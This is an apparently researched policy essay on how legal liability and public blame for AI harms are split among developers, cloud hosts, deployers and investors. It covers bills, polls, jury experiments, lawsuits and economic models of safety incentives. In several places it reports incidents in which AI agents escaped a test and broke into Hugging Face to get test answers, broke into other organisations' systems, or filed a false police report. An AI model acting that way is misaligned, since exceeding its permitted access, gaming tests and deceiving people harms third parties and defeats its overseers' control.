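Congress may not pass these bills. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Only one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors is a Republican. Developers are also lobbying for their own versions. Anthropic circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

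### Bills that would limit developers' liability

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors that AI makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. Under the text on congress.wiki, the main condition for immunity is that the developer publish a *model card*, which describes the model's training data, testing, uses and limitations, and a *model specification*, which describes how the developer intends the model to behave. The immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud.

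Lummis argued that predictable rules would encourage safer development, and that professionals should remain responsible for checking the advice they give. This argument has some merit, since a pharmacist who asks Claude about a dose can look it up before handing over the medicine. The patients who used the chatbot had no professional to check Claude's answers, so the RISE Act would probably not protect Anthropic from their lawsuits.

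The argument is weaker when a professional cannot easily detect the error. A lawyer can check whether a case exists, but a radiologist may have no practical way of knowing that a model misses one rare kind of tumor. Publishing the model card helps only if the developer has found the flaw and describes it clearly.

Illinois SB 3444 would protect frontier developers from liability for disasters, which it defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and transparency reports. It could also satisfy the protocol requirement in other ways, including through an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for testing.

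OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that the bill focused on the most serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, and that it would help avoid inconsistent state rules. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that a transparency law should not excuse developers from liability. The objection is persuasive, because a developer could write a poor protocol, follow it carelessly without being reckless, and owe nothing for a catastrophe. The frontier law Illinois enacted is a different bill, SB 315.

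Both immunities protect developers. A victim who could no longer sue the developer would have more reason to sue the deployer or the host, which usually have less control over the model.

By contrast, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, would make developers liable for harm from their products, and deployers liable in some circumstances, such as when they substantially modify a system. It would also restrict "unconscionable" limits on liability in contracts, possibly including clauses like Anthropic's cap of one year's fees. Foreign providers would have to register an agent in the United States, which would partly solve the problem with Qwen.

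### The laws compared by role

In the table, "host" includes a cloud company that also sells the model. A company with two roles has the duties of both, so Amazon could have the duties of a frontier developer because of its own Nova models but have no duties as the host of Claude.

| | Developer | Host | Deployer | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Reports, safety framework, penalties | None | None | None |
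| **RAISE Act** | Similar to SB 53, plus a disclosure statement | None | None | None |
| **AB 316** | Loses the autonomy defense | Loses it only if it developed, modified or used the AI | Loses the autonomy defense | None |
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill) | Evaluations, possible blocking orders | None described | None described | None described |
| **MONITOR Act** (bill) | Needs approval for release | None described | None described | None described |
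| **SAFE AI Act** (draft) | Government testing, safety standards, liability to third parties | None described | None described | None described |
| **RISE Act** (bill) | Immune from some claims | No immunity | The professional remains responsible | No change |
| **SB 3444** (Illinois bill) | Immune from some claims over disasters | No immunity | No immunity | No change |
| **AI LEAD Act** (bill) | Liable for harm from its product | Liable only if it counts as a developer or deployer | Liable in some circumstances | None |

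California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and several federal know-your-customer proposals would have required cloud hosts to check some customers.

The argument for leaving out hosts and investors is that the developer has the most control, so it should have the duties. If the developer is the only regulated company, it cannot tell the regulator that another company was responsible for safety. If Amazon also had to approve Anthropic's tests, each might rely on the other, and Amazon would learn more about a competitor's models. Duties for shareholders would raise similar problems, since many have no vote and no access to the test results.

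The gap also exempts companies that share the profit. Amazon gains from its investment in Anthropic and from hosting and selling Claude, but no American statute on frontier models imposes any duty on it in return. If Anthropic could not pay for the harm from a disaster, Amazon would lose its investment but would not have to compensate the victims out of those gains.

A developer's control is a good reason to give it the duties of testing and release, but not to exempt hosts from every duty, because hosts sometimes have control too. On Bedrock, for example, AWS rather than Anthropic reviews Fable's flagged traffic. SB 53 allows penalties against Anthropic for breaking its safety framework, but it does not require AWS to do those reviews well or to report its findings to Anthropic or the state.

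## Whom do the public, the press and plaintiffs hold responsible?

The public focuses on developers less consistently than American lawmakers do. People blame the developer when it is the company they have heard of, but many blame the business that used the model, the person who gave it instructions, or the AI itself. Polls and experiments measure blame directly, and lawsuits provide further evidence because every plaintiff has to decide whom to sue.

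### What polls find

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into another company's systems. After reports of such incidents, the pollster YouGov asked the British public who bears the most responsibility for them. Fifty-six percent chose "the company that built and deployed the AI system," 14 percent the individual researchers or engineers, 8 percent the government or regulators, and 7 percent the company whose systems the AI had breached. On prevention, 64 percent wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes, and 24 percent favored self-regulation.

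The wording treats developer and deployer as one company. That suits an incident in which a developer was testing its own models, but it doesn't show whom people blame when the two are different firms. An older YouGov poll, from 2024, separated them. In it, 54 percent of respondents put the main responsibility for wrong information from a company's chatbot on "the company using the chatbot," 26 percent on the chatbot's developer, and only 3 percent on the customers.

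If that pattern holds, most people would blame the pharmacy rather than Anthropic for a wrong dose, although only Anthropic can retrain Claude. But they might mean different things by responsibility. A customer can expect the pharmacy to explain and correct what its chatbot said without believing that the pharmacy caused the error.

The closest polling on intermediaries concerns social media platforms. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which 1,000 US adults ranked four parties by responsibility for harmful AI-generated political content. Twelve percent ranked the platform that carried the content first, and 32 percent ranked it second. Platforms show people the content, but most users never learn which cloud host ran the model.

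### What experiments find

Pollsters usually ask people to name one culprit, but juries can divide fault among several. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read about two of four invented accidents, such as an AI agent deleting a business's files, and divided 100 percent of the fault for each among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks for both accidents, 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault at least once.

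The researchers then explained that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked the participants to divide the fault among the other three parties. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim rather than the deployer.

One participant first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. In the second round, the deployer's share fell to 30 percent, while the victim's rose to 25 and the user's to 45. If the victim had lost $100,000 and a court reduced the award by the victim's share of fault, the change would cost the victim $15,000.

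Part of this effect is arithmetic, since scaling up the three remaining shares in proportion would also raise the victim's. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift toward the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27 percent). Participants blamed the AI most often in the two accidents where the deployer had contributed to the harm, so the AI may attract blame that would otherwise go to a company.

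*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a smaller user study of manipulative chatbots, had similar results. In a scenario where the chatbot concealed its reasoning, 13 participants blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user.

Nguyen and colleagues did not ask about the developer separately. They reasoned that a developer and a deployer are probably both corporations and can divide the liability by contract. Anthropic and a large bank can do this, but a small pharmacy accepts standard terms that leave it with most of the loss.

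*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) did include the developer. In one of its experiments, 159 people in the UK and the US read about an AI that hacked into bank accounts. In the first version, a malicious user ordered the hack, and the developer had released the AI to beat its competitors even though tests had shown that it could attack banks. In the second version, the user only asked the AI to make money, the AI decided to hack the accounts, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated each party separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

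Participants considered the developer a major cause in both versions of the scenario, although it was far removed from the hack. They blamed the malicious user more than the developer, but thought the developer better able to foresee the harm. They judged the developer about the same whether it had ignored its test results or never run the tests. American aiding-and-abetting law treats these cases very differently because it requires actual knowledge. If people judge hosts as they judged this developer, they could still blame a host that escaped liability by not looking at a model's behavior.

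Mentioning the developer also lowered participants' ratings of the user, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. When the user had only asked for money, participants gave the user an average rating of 25 as a cause, compared with 51 from a different group that read about a single AI system. The list of parties in a study therefore affects how much blame each receives.

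### What the studies leave out

None of these studies asked about a cloud host or an investor. Some do not distinguish the firms that build a model from those that use it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, asked people to rank the user, the AI, and its "developer or deployer".

Nobody gave participants the chance to blame hosts or investors, so we can't conclude that the public considers them blameless. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that people will blame a distant company if they know what it did wrong. Participants might therefore blame a host that had ignored warnings more than one that only rented out working servers. This is a guess based on how people judge developers, and there is even less evidence about investors.

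### Whom plaintiffs choose to sue

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states announced lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated their suits and used the same lawyers. The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was harmful. They cite cases in which the chatbot encouraged delusions, failed to discourage suicide or gave dangerous medical advice. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

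In November four nonprofit groups sued five developers together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies are building systems they neither understand nor control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI separately on November 16.

| Plaintiff | Date in 2026 | Defendants | Outside investors or hosts |
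|---|---|---|---|
| **Florida** | June 1 | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman | None |
| **Eight other states** | October 14 | OpenAI | None reported |
| **Four nonprofits** | November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Google and SpaceX, but as developers |
| **California** | November 16 | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | None |

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI and one of its hosts, does not appear in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the nonprofits' suit or California's. The nonprofits also left out Nvidia and Amazon, although Amazon develops its own Nova models and backs Anthropic.

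Google and SpaceX also supply Anthropic, but the nonprofits sued them as "Frontier AI Companies" that develop dangerous systems themselves. Their inclusion as defendants is therefore not evidence that plaintiffs have started suing hosts.

The choice of defendants doesn't show that the plaintiffs consider Microsoft or Amazon innocent. The states accuse OpenAI of making misleading claims about safety, and Microsoft did not make those claims. The nonprofits want a court order to change how companies develop AI, so they need defendants who can make that change. A plaintiff seeking compensation has more reason to add a rich backer. The family in *Garcia* sued Google, and the family in the Adams case sued Microsoft.

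In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior said that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the break-in over roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

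Officials went directly to OpenAI because it had built the models and was running the test. More than a dozen attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, and California subpoenaed it in September before suing. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

California wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Microsoft is not a defendant, so it would keep any gains from its stake in OpenAI.

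A coalition of state attorneys general was already investigating OpenAI in June, before the intrusion, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported. The October suits cite the intrusion, and Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

Blame then spread to OpenAI's competitors. The nonprofits' complaint begins with the Hugging Face incident and goes on to other reported incidents. Some involve OpenAI, such as an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. Others involve Anthropic, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

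OpenAI encouraged this wider view. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson complained that California was singling the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This argument could help OpenAI with the public, but it also gives regulators a reason to investigate other developers. It does not direct attention to the companies that financed OpenAI or rented it computers.

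### The Grok image scandal

In early January 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were asking Grok to "undress" women and, in some reported cases, children in photographs. xAI operated both Grok and X at the time, so the same company had built the model, put it into a product and published the images.

With no separate deployer to blame, X held users responsible. Its safety team warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. An article in Tech Policy Press objected that Grok is not a neutral tool like Photoshop, because X publishes the images Grok makes.

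British officials pursued the company as well as users. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, contacted both X and xAI, according to its *Statement in response to Grok AI on X* (2026). Ofcom, the communications regulator, was investigating X by mid-January. The government also moved to make creating or sharing such images a priority offense, according to Full Fact's *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026).

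In a YouGov poll, 96 percent of Britons said AI companies should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images of children, and 87 percent said the same about images of adults. The question was about what companies should be allowed to do, so the answers do not show how people would have divided the blame between xAI and the users.

Futurism's *We All Hate This* described pressure on Apple and Google as well, for keeping X in their app stores even though it broke the stores' rules. An app store resembles a distributor, but Apple could not filter individual requests as AWS can on Bedrock. It could only remove the whole app, including the parts of X unrelated to Grok.

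In the coverage and official responses described here, no one made a similar demand of a cloud host or an investor. xAI ran its own large data centers, so it had no outside host as prominent as AWS is for Claude. App stores are also easier targets, because the public knows them and can see whether they have removed an app.

### Why visible brands draw blame

Neither incident shows whether people blame a company for being visible or for being in control, because OpenAI and xAI were both. The 2024 YouGov poll is more useful because twice as many people blamed the company using someone else's chatbot as blamed the developer, even though the company using it usually has less control over the model.

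The simplest explanation is that people blame the company they dealt with. The passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misled had bought a ticket from Air Canada and may not have known who built the chatbot. The company with its name on a product has also usually made the promises about it, and customers can reasonably hold the company to them.

News coverage can add to the effect, because a headline has room for only a few names. CBS News headlined its story on the nonprofits' suit against five developers *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026).

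People can blame the most visible company for something another company controlled. If AWS's reviewers missed an attack on Bedrock, for example, reporters would probably still describe it as an attack using Claude. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that firms can suffer reputational damage from problems that began elsewhere in the supply chain.

Warnings to users may not help the visible company much. One participant in *The Siren Song of LLMs* thought a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area", and some others saw disclaimers as an attempt to deflect blame. The pharmacy has to warn patients that Claude's answers may be wrong, but the warning might make patients trust the pharmacy less without making them any angrier at Anthropic.

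### Does the damage reach investors and hosts?

Investors and hosts might care about a developer's reputation even if they are not well known themselves. If a scandal lowers the developer's value, drives away its customers or upsets its staff, its backers could lose money too.

The evidence from Grok is mixed. YouGov's January poll found that the image scandal had barely changed opinions of Musk or X, which were already very unpopular. YouGov's brand index, which runs from –100 to +100, later put Grok at –17.8 in the UK, compared with an average of –2.9 for AI companies, but YouGov could not say whether the cause was Musk, the controversies or both. Grok is a poor test for Amazon or Microsoft, which have more goodwill to lose than Musk or X but are also much less closely associated with the models they back.

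Share prices may be the strongest connection. Amazon valued its notes and shares in Anthropic at about $239 billion at the end of September 2026, so a 10 percent fall in their value would cost it about $24 billion on paper. That is far more than the fines under most laws that apply to Anthropic itself.

So far, however, Amazon has made large gains despite the incidents. The same holdings had more than tripled in value since the end of March, and new investment explains little of the increase. During those six months, Anthropic disclosed that its agents, like OpenAI's, had broken into outside organizations' systems. Anthropic's record share sale followed in November. The incidents may have reduced Amazon's gains, but they did not force it to take a loss.

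Employees put pressure mainly on the developer. The October suits rely partly on whistleblowers and other internal critics who said OpenAI was doing too little about known dangers. Employees of a host or investor usually know less about a model's tests, so they have less to object to or reveal.

Customers may be the weakest source of pressure on a host. If the pharmacy loses confidence in Claude, it can switch to an OpenAI or Qwen model without leaving Bedrock, so AWS keeps the customer that Anthropic loses. Google is in a similar position, since a scandal over Claude would reduce the value of its Anthropic shares but might also bring new customers to Gemini.

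## Does dividing responsibility weaken the incentive to make models safe?

If Claude caused a serious accident, Anthropic, its backers and its customers would each bear part of the loss, and uncompensated victims would bear the rest. A firm that bears only part of a loss has less reason to spend money to prevent it. Whether that makes models less safe depends on which firm can take precautions and how much that firm stands to lose.

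Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that has a 2 percent chance of disabling part of a country's power grid and causing $50 billion of damage. A $200 million monitoring system would cut the chance to 1 percent, which reduces the expected damage by 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million. A single company that built, hosted and sold the model would buy this system if it expected to pay for the damage and could afford to. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate such a risk this precisely, but they show how the incentive changes when several firms are involved.

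Researchers have described four ways in which dividing the work among firms can stop any of them from paying for a safeguard. It may be unclear who is at fault, firms may not know what happens beyond their direct partners, the developer may be unable to pay for the harm, or each firm may wait for another to act. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

### When nobody is clearly at fault

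Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the "problem of many hands" in government. When many officials contribute to a policy, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought that blaming whoever was in charge, or everyone at once, distorted the idea of responsibility. He thought it better to ask whether each official had helped cause the outcome and had acted willingly.

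The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, extended it to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). They argue that a person deserves blame for a harm if they caused it and acted wrongly, and that machine learning makes both harder to establish. One team chooses the data, another trains the model, often starting from one that another company built, and a third decides whether it is good enough. Errors are also easy to excuse. If a model that detects skin cancer is right 94 percent of the time, its developer can present each missed cancer as an expected error instead of someone's mistake.

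Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions of the problem. In a *responsibility void*, several people together cause an outcome for which none of them is responsible. This could happen if the developer, the host and the electricity company all followed accepted practice and their systems failed only in combination. When responsibility is *fragmented*, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The developer might be responsible for the agent's decision to shut down a substation, and the electricity company for having no manual override.

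Either version can weaken the incentive to buy the safeguard. If a well-funded developer thought victims could prove its fault after only one accident in five, the safeguard would save it $100 million instead of $500 million, and the developer wouldn't buy it. The safeguard would be worth the cost only if the developer expected to pay after at least two accidents in five.

This argument assumes that a firm pays only if someone can prove its individual fault, and that such proof is hard to find. Better records would make fault easier to prove. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing these harms a solvable technical problem, although *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that different inputs to an AI system can produce the same output, so the output alone may not reveal where an error began. Law can also reduce the need for proof of fault, as the EU's product liability rules do.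 If a rule assigned a particular test to the developer, skipping it would be a fault regardless of what the other firms did.

### When firms cannot see beyond their direct partners

A firm that is willing to pay for safety may still not know that a danger exists. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of what a firm can see the "accountability horizon". A firm usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps those companies' own partners, but little beyond that. Even the developer doesn't know every use that customers make of its model, and the customers don't know how the developer trained it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often no firm knows enough to assess the risks reliably, which is a problem for laws that depend on risk assessments, including the EU's AI Act.

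System prompts, the standing instructions that a firm gives a model before a user's question, are a simple example. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that each firm in the chain can add its own prompt but cannot see the others'. Suppose a software company tells a model to always give a definite answer, and a pharmacy that buys the software tells the model to answer questions about doses. Each instruction may be sensible alone, but together they could make the chatbot guess at a dose instead of referring the patient to a pharmacist.

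In the power-grid example, the developer may not know that an electricity company has connected the agent to its grid controls. It might therefore estimate the chance of the accident at 0.5 percent without the safeguard and 0.25 percent with it. The safeguard would seem to save only $125 million in expected damages, and the developer would decline to add it even if it could afford the damages.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons for the lack of information: commercial confidentiality, firms not knowing about risks they have created, and risks that appear only when different firms' technologies interact. Firms can solve the confidentiality problem by contract. For example, Anthropic cannot read the Fable traffic that AWS stores on Bedrock because of the terms the two companies chose, and they could choose different ones. But a contract cannot provide information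 that nobody has, so someone has to test the whole system to find the risks that arise from interactions.

The mechanism depends on a firm acting differently if it knew more. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking how data moves between firms, checking customers' identities and purposes, and monitoring for misuse, but they warn that customer checks and monitoring reveal only one or two steps of the chain. Full information would not help if the developer already understood the danger and found it cheaper to ignore.

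### When the developer cannot pay for the harm

The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this case in a 1986 paper on the "judgment proof problem". A firm cannot pay more than it has, so its liability stops growing once the harm exceeds its assets. If the developer has $10 billion that victims could recover in court, it loses $10 billion in the accident whether the damage is $50 billion or $500 billion. Cutting the chance of the accident by one percentage point then saves the developer $100 million in expected losses, half of what the safeguard costs. The developer would need at least $20 billion at stake to break even on the safeguard.

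The limit also makes the firm indifferent to how bad a disaster would be. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under *strict liability*, which makes the developer liable regardless of how careful it was, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

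A firm that has already caused one disaster may become more reckless. If a developer owes victims $50 billion but has only $10 billion, a second accident costs it nothing more, while a risky new product might earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan calls this "gambling for resurrection" and worries that a developer in financial trouble would race even faster to build more powerful AI.

Ramakrishnan thinks that a *negligence* rule, which makes a firm pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, works better when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. If a court would excuse the developer for having installed the safeguard, installing it would remove the developer's whole expected liability of $200 million (2 percent of $10 billion) instead of halving it. The safeguard also costs $200 million, so a small additional reason, such as avoiding legal fees, might persuade the developer to install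 it.

The advantage has limits, as another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows. A developer with $5 billion faces a possible $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety programs:

| Program | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected payment if liable regardless of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| **Advanced** | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
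| **Comprehensive** | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic program because it has the lowest total cost. If courts treated the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would choose that instead, since spending $50 million would remove all liability. Ramakrishnan expects a negligence rule to encourage the comprehensive program too, and it might to some extent, but on these figures the developer would still prefer to spend $10 million on the basic program and risk being found negligent. The comprehensive program would nevertheless be well worth the money to society, since it would prevent $800 million more in expected harm than the advanced program for an extra $150 million.

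Shavell's argument applies when the harm exceeds what the firm can lose and no regulator or insurer requires the precaution. It may not apply to the richest developers in accidents of this size. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed and might be able to pay a $50 billion claim, although in a bankruptcy its lenders and suppliers would compete with the victims for the money. The argument applies more clearly to a smaller developer, or to a disaster costing trillions.

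### When each firm waits for another

Now suppose the law also makes the host and an investor liable, but only for their own shares of the harm. The developer is responsible for 60 percent, the host for 30 percent and the investor for 10 percent. The host and the investor can pay their shares of $15 billion and $5 billion, but the developer has only $10 billion to pay its share of $30 billion.

The safeguard saves the developer $100 million, the host $150 million and the investor $50 million. No firm saves enough to justify paying the full $200 million cost alone. But together they save $300 million, so all three would gain if they split the cost so that each paid less than it saved.

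They might fail to agree because each would prefer the others to pay. The developer and the host together save $250 million, enough to buy the safeguard without the investor, so the investor could refuse to contribute and still save $50 million. If the host expected the developer to give in first, it might refuse too.

When people produce something jointly and nobody can observe how much each contributes, each receives only part of the benefit of working harder. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that they will do too little under any rule that divides exactly what they produce among them. An outsider can solve the problem by penalizing everyone when the result is bad. In the power-grid example, a regulator that fined every firm $50 billion after an accident would give each solvent firm a reason to pay for the safeguard, even if no other firm contributed.

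Making one person responsible may also help. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* argues that this can solve a free-rider problem in a team. The Coalition for Secure AI has a similar rule that each component should have exactly one accountable party, but the chosen firm would still need enough money and enough control over the model.

The free-rider argument is weakest for large firms that already work closely together. Anthropic and Amazon have negotiated a computing agreement worth at least $110 billion, so they could probably agree on how to share the cost of a $200 million safeguard. They would still need a way to check that Anthropic had installed it.

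Free riding is more plausible among customers. If 10,000 customers shared the $500 million benefit equally, each would save $50,000, and none would pay for the whole safeguard alone. The developer could install it and charge each customer $20,000 more, but a customer such as a small pharmacy might not be able to tell whether it worked. Anthropic's standard terms leave most losses with such customers, who cannot easily act together.

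### What joint and several liability would change

If liability were joint and several instead, victims could take the developer's $10 billion and recover the remaining $40 billion from the host. The safeguard would then reduce the host's expected payment by 1 percent of $40 billion, or $400 million. The host would gain by paying for the safeguard itself, or by refusing to run the model without it.

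| Liability rule | Developer saves | Host saves | Investor saves | Total | Does one firm gain by paying the whole cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the developer is liable** | $100 million | None | None | $100 million | No |
| **Proportionate shares** | $100 million | $150 million | $50 million | $300 million | No |
| **Joint and several, with the host covering the shortfall** | $100 million | $400 million | None | $500 million | Yes, the host |

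The result for the host depends on several assumptions:

- The host is legally liable. In the United States, a host that only rents out servers probably is not.
- Victims always sue, win and recover their full loss.
- The host has at least $40 billion and cannot pass the loss to an insurer, the investor or its customers.
- The firms know the probabilities and consider only their expected costs.
- The host can observe whether the developer has installed the safeguard and whether it works.

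The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. If the host could observe the safeguard, it could lower its price by $400 million for a developer that installed it. The developer would then gain $500 million, including its own saving, and would be willing to spend $200 million on the safeguard. If the host could not tell whether the safeguard was installed, it would have to charge the same price either way, and the developer would have no more reason to install it than before.

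Joint and several liability could also stop useful work. Even with the safeguard, the host would expect to pay $400 million, so it would refuse a contract that earned it less. Ramakrishnan similarly objects that under strict liability, developers would pay for the harm their models cause but capture only part of the benefit, so they might not release some models that would do more good than harm.

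The table also shows that dividing responsibility does not always weaken the incentive. Proportionate shares triple the firms' combined savings compared with making a poor developer solely liable, because they bring in firms that can pay. Division does more damage when the developer is rich enough to pay for the whole accident. If solely liable, that developer would buy a safeguard costing $400 million because it would save $500 million. With only 60 percent of the liability, it would save $300 million and would not buy it.

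### When a rule for one firm lets another do less

Regulators can require safety instead of waiting to impose liability, but they still have to choose which firms to regulate. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a weak rule could make a product less safe. Their model has a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a deployer that adapts it for a particular use. The steps are as follows:

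1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for either firm or both.
2. The firms agree how to split the revenue from the product.
3. The developer chooses how safe to make the model, or withdraws.
4. The deployer can make it safer still, leave it unchanged or withdraw.
5. The firms divide the revenue, which is higher for a safer product.

If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, let β₀ be the safety the developer provides, β₁ the final level and δ the developer's share of the revenue. Leaving out constants, the profits are:

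- Developer: δβ₁ − β₀²
- Deployer: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Each firm receives its share of the revenue and pays for the safety it adds. The cost rises with the square of the safety added, so each improvement costs more than the last. The table shows the results of an equal revenue split.

| | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
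| **No rules** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| **Deployer must reach 0.49** | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| **Developer must reach 0.50 and deployer 1** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Without rules, the developer and deployer reach a safety level of 0.50. If the regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.49, the developer knows the deployer will meet the requirement on its own, because barely making a profit is still better than withdrawing. The developer therefore contributes nothing to safety and earns more, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been without the rule.

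The decline could be larger. With an equal split, any requirement above 0.375 and below 0.50 reduces safety, by almost a quarter at most. A lower requirement changes nothing, and one of 0.50 or more cannot reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement on the deployer will reduce safety whenever both firms receive part of the revenue.

Negotiating the revenue split does not prevent this. In the paper's main example, the firms choose the split that maximizes their combined profit, and the developer takes about 88 percent of the revenue. Each firm then does half of the safety work and the deployer makes no profit, but safety still falls to 0.49.

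The last row of the table is more encouraging, because both firms earn more and the product is twice as safe. The firms would not reach this result without the rules. Once the developer had provided 0.50, the deployer could raise its profit from 0.25 to 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. The developer would foresee this and provide less from the start. This is another case of Holmström's problem, which rules for both firms solve by making each firm's promise credible.

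Laufer and colleagues also tested a version in which the firms choose performance as well as safety. They solved 49,686 games with different rules and revenue splits, and again found that weak requirements aimed mainly at the deployer could backfire, while roughly balanced ones could benefit both firms.

The model leaves out hosts, investors, victims and liability, all of which matter in a real accident. It assumes that customers pay more for safety, that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly, and that the deployer can replace any safety work the developer skips. But a pharmacy that uses Claude cannot retrain it. If the deployer could not make up for the skipped work, it might withdraw, and the developer would have more reason to do its part.

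The paper is therefore more useful as a warning about rules that put duties on the wrong parties than as a prediction. The warning would apply most directly to a law that required pharmacies to check their chatbots but put no duties on developers. California's SB 53 does the reverse, and the EU's AI Act assigns duties to both. Requiring hosts to check models could have a similar effect if it let developers test less, but the paper does not examine that case.

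### When liability discourages firms from looking for danger

If a developer's tests reveal a flaw in its model, the test records can help victims prove that the flaw caused their injuries and that the company knew about it. That knowledge can also expose the company to punitive damages, which are meant as punishment and are added to the victim's compensation. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits can therefore discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find.

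If juries tripled the damages against companies that knew about a flaw, a developer that found a flaw and released the model anyway would owe three times as much as one that had never looked. A developer that expected to find problems too expensive to fix would then have a financial reason not to test.

Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but Ramakrishnan considers it especially worrying for AI. Regulators often require those manufacturers to test their products and disclose risks, whereas governments and the public depend heavily on AI developers to find out what their models can do. SB 53 reduces this problem only partly, because it lets large developers decide what to promise in their safety frameworks.

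Strict liability would not remove the temptation, since evidence that a developer knew of a danger could still increase the damages. Strict liability could also lead a developer concerned only with liability to release a model for download, even if that were more dangerous. If an attacker uses a model through the developer's own service, the records may show which model helped, but if the attacker downloads the model and runs it privately, victims may never be able to prove that. Under a negligence rule, the developer would at least have to consider that a jury might find the decision to allow downloads careless.

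But a company can also use its tests to defend itself. Adam Raine, a teenager, died by suicide after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI, accusing it of rushing GPT-4o to market, and the company replied that the model had passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health. A developer that tests carefully and acts on the results may therefore be safer in court than one that doesn't test. Developers are most tempted to avoid testing when they don't intend to act on bad results.

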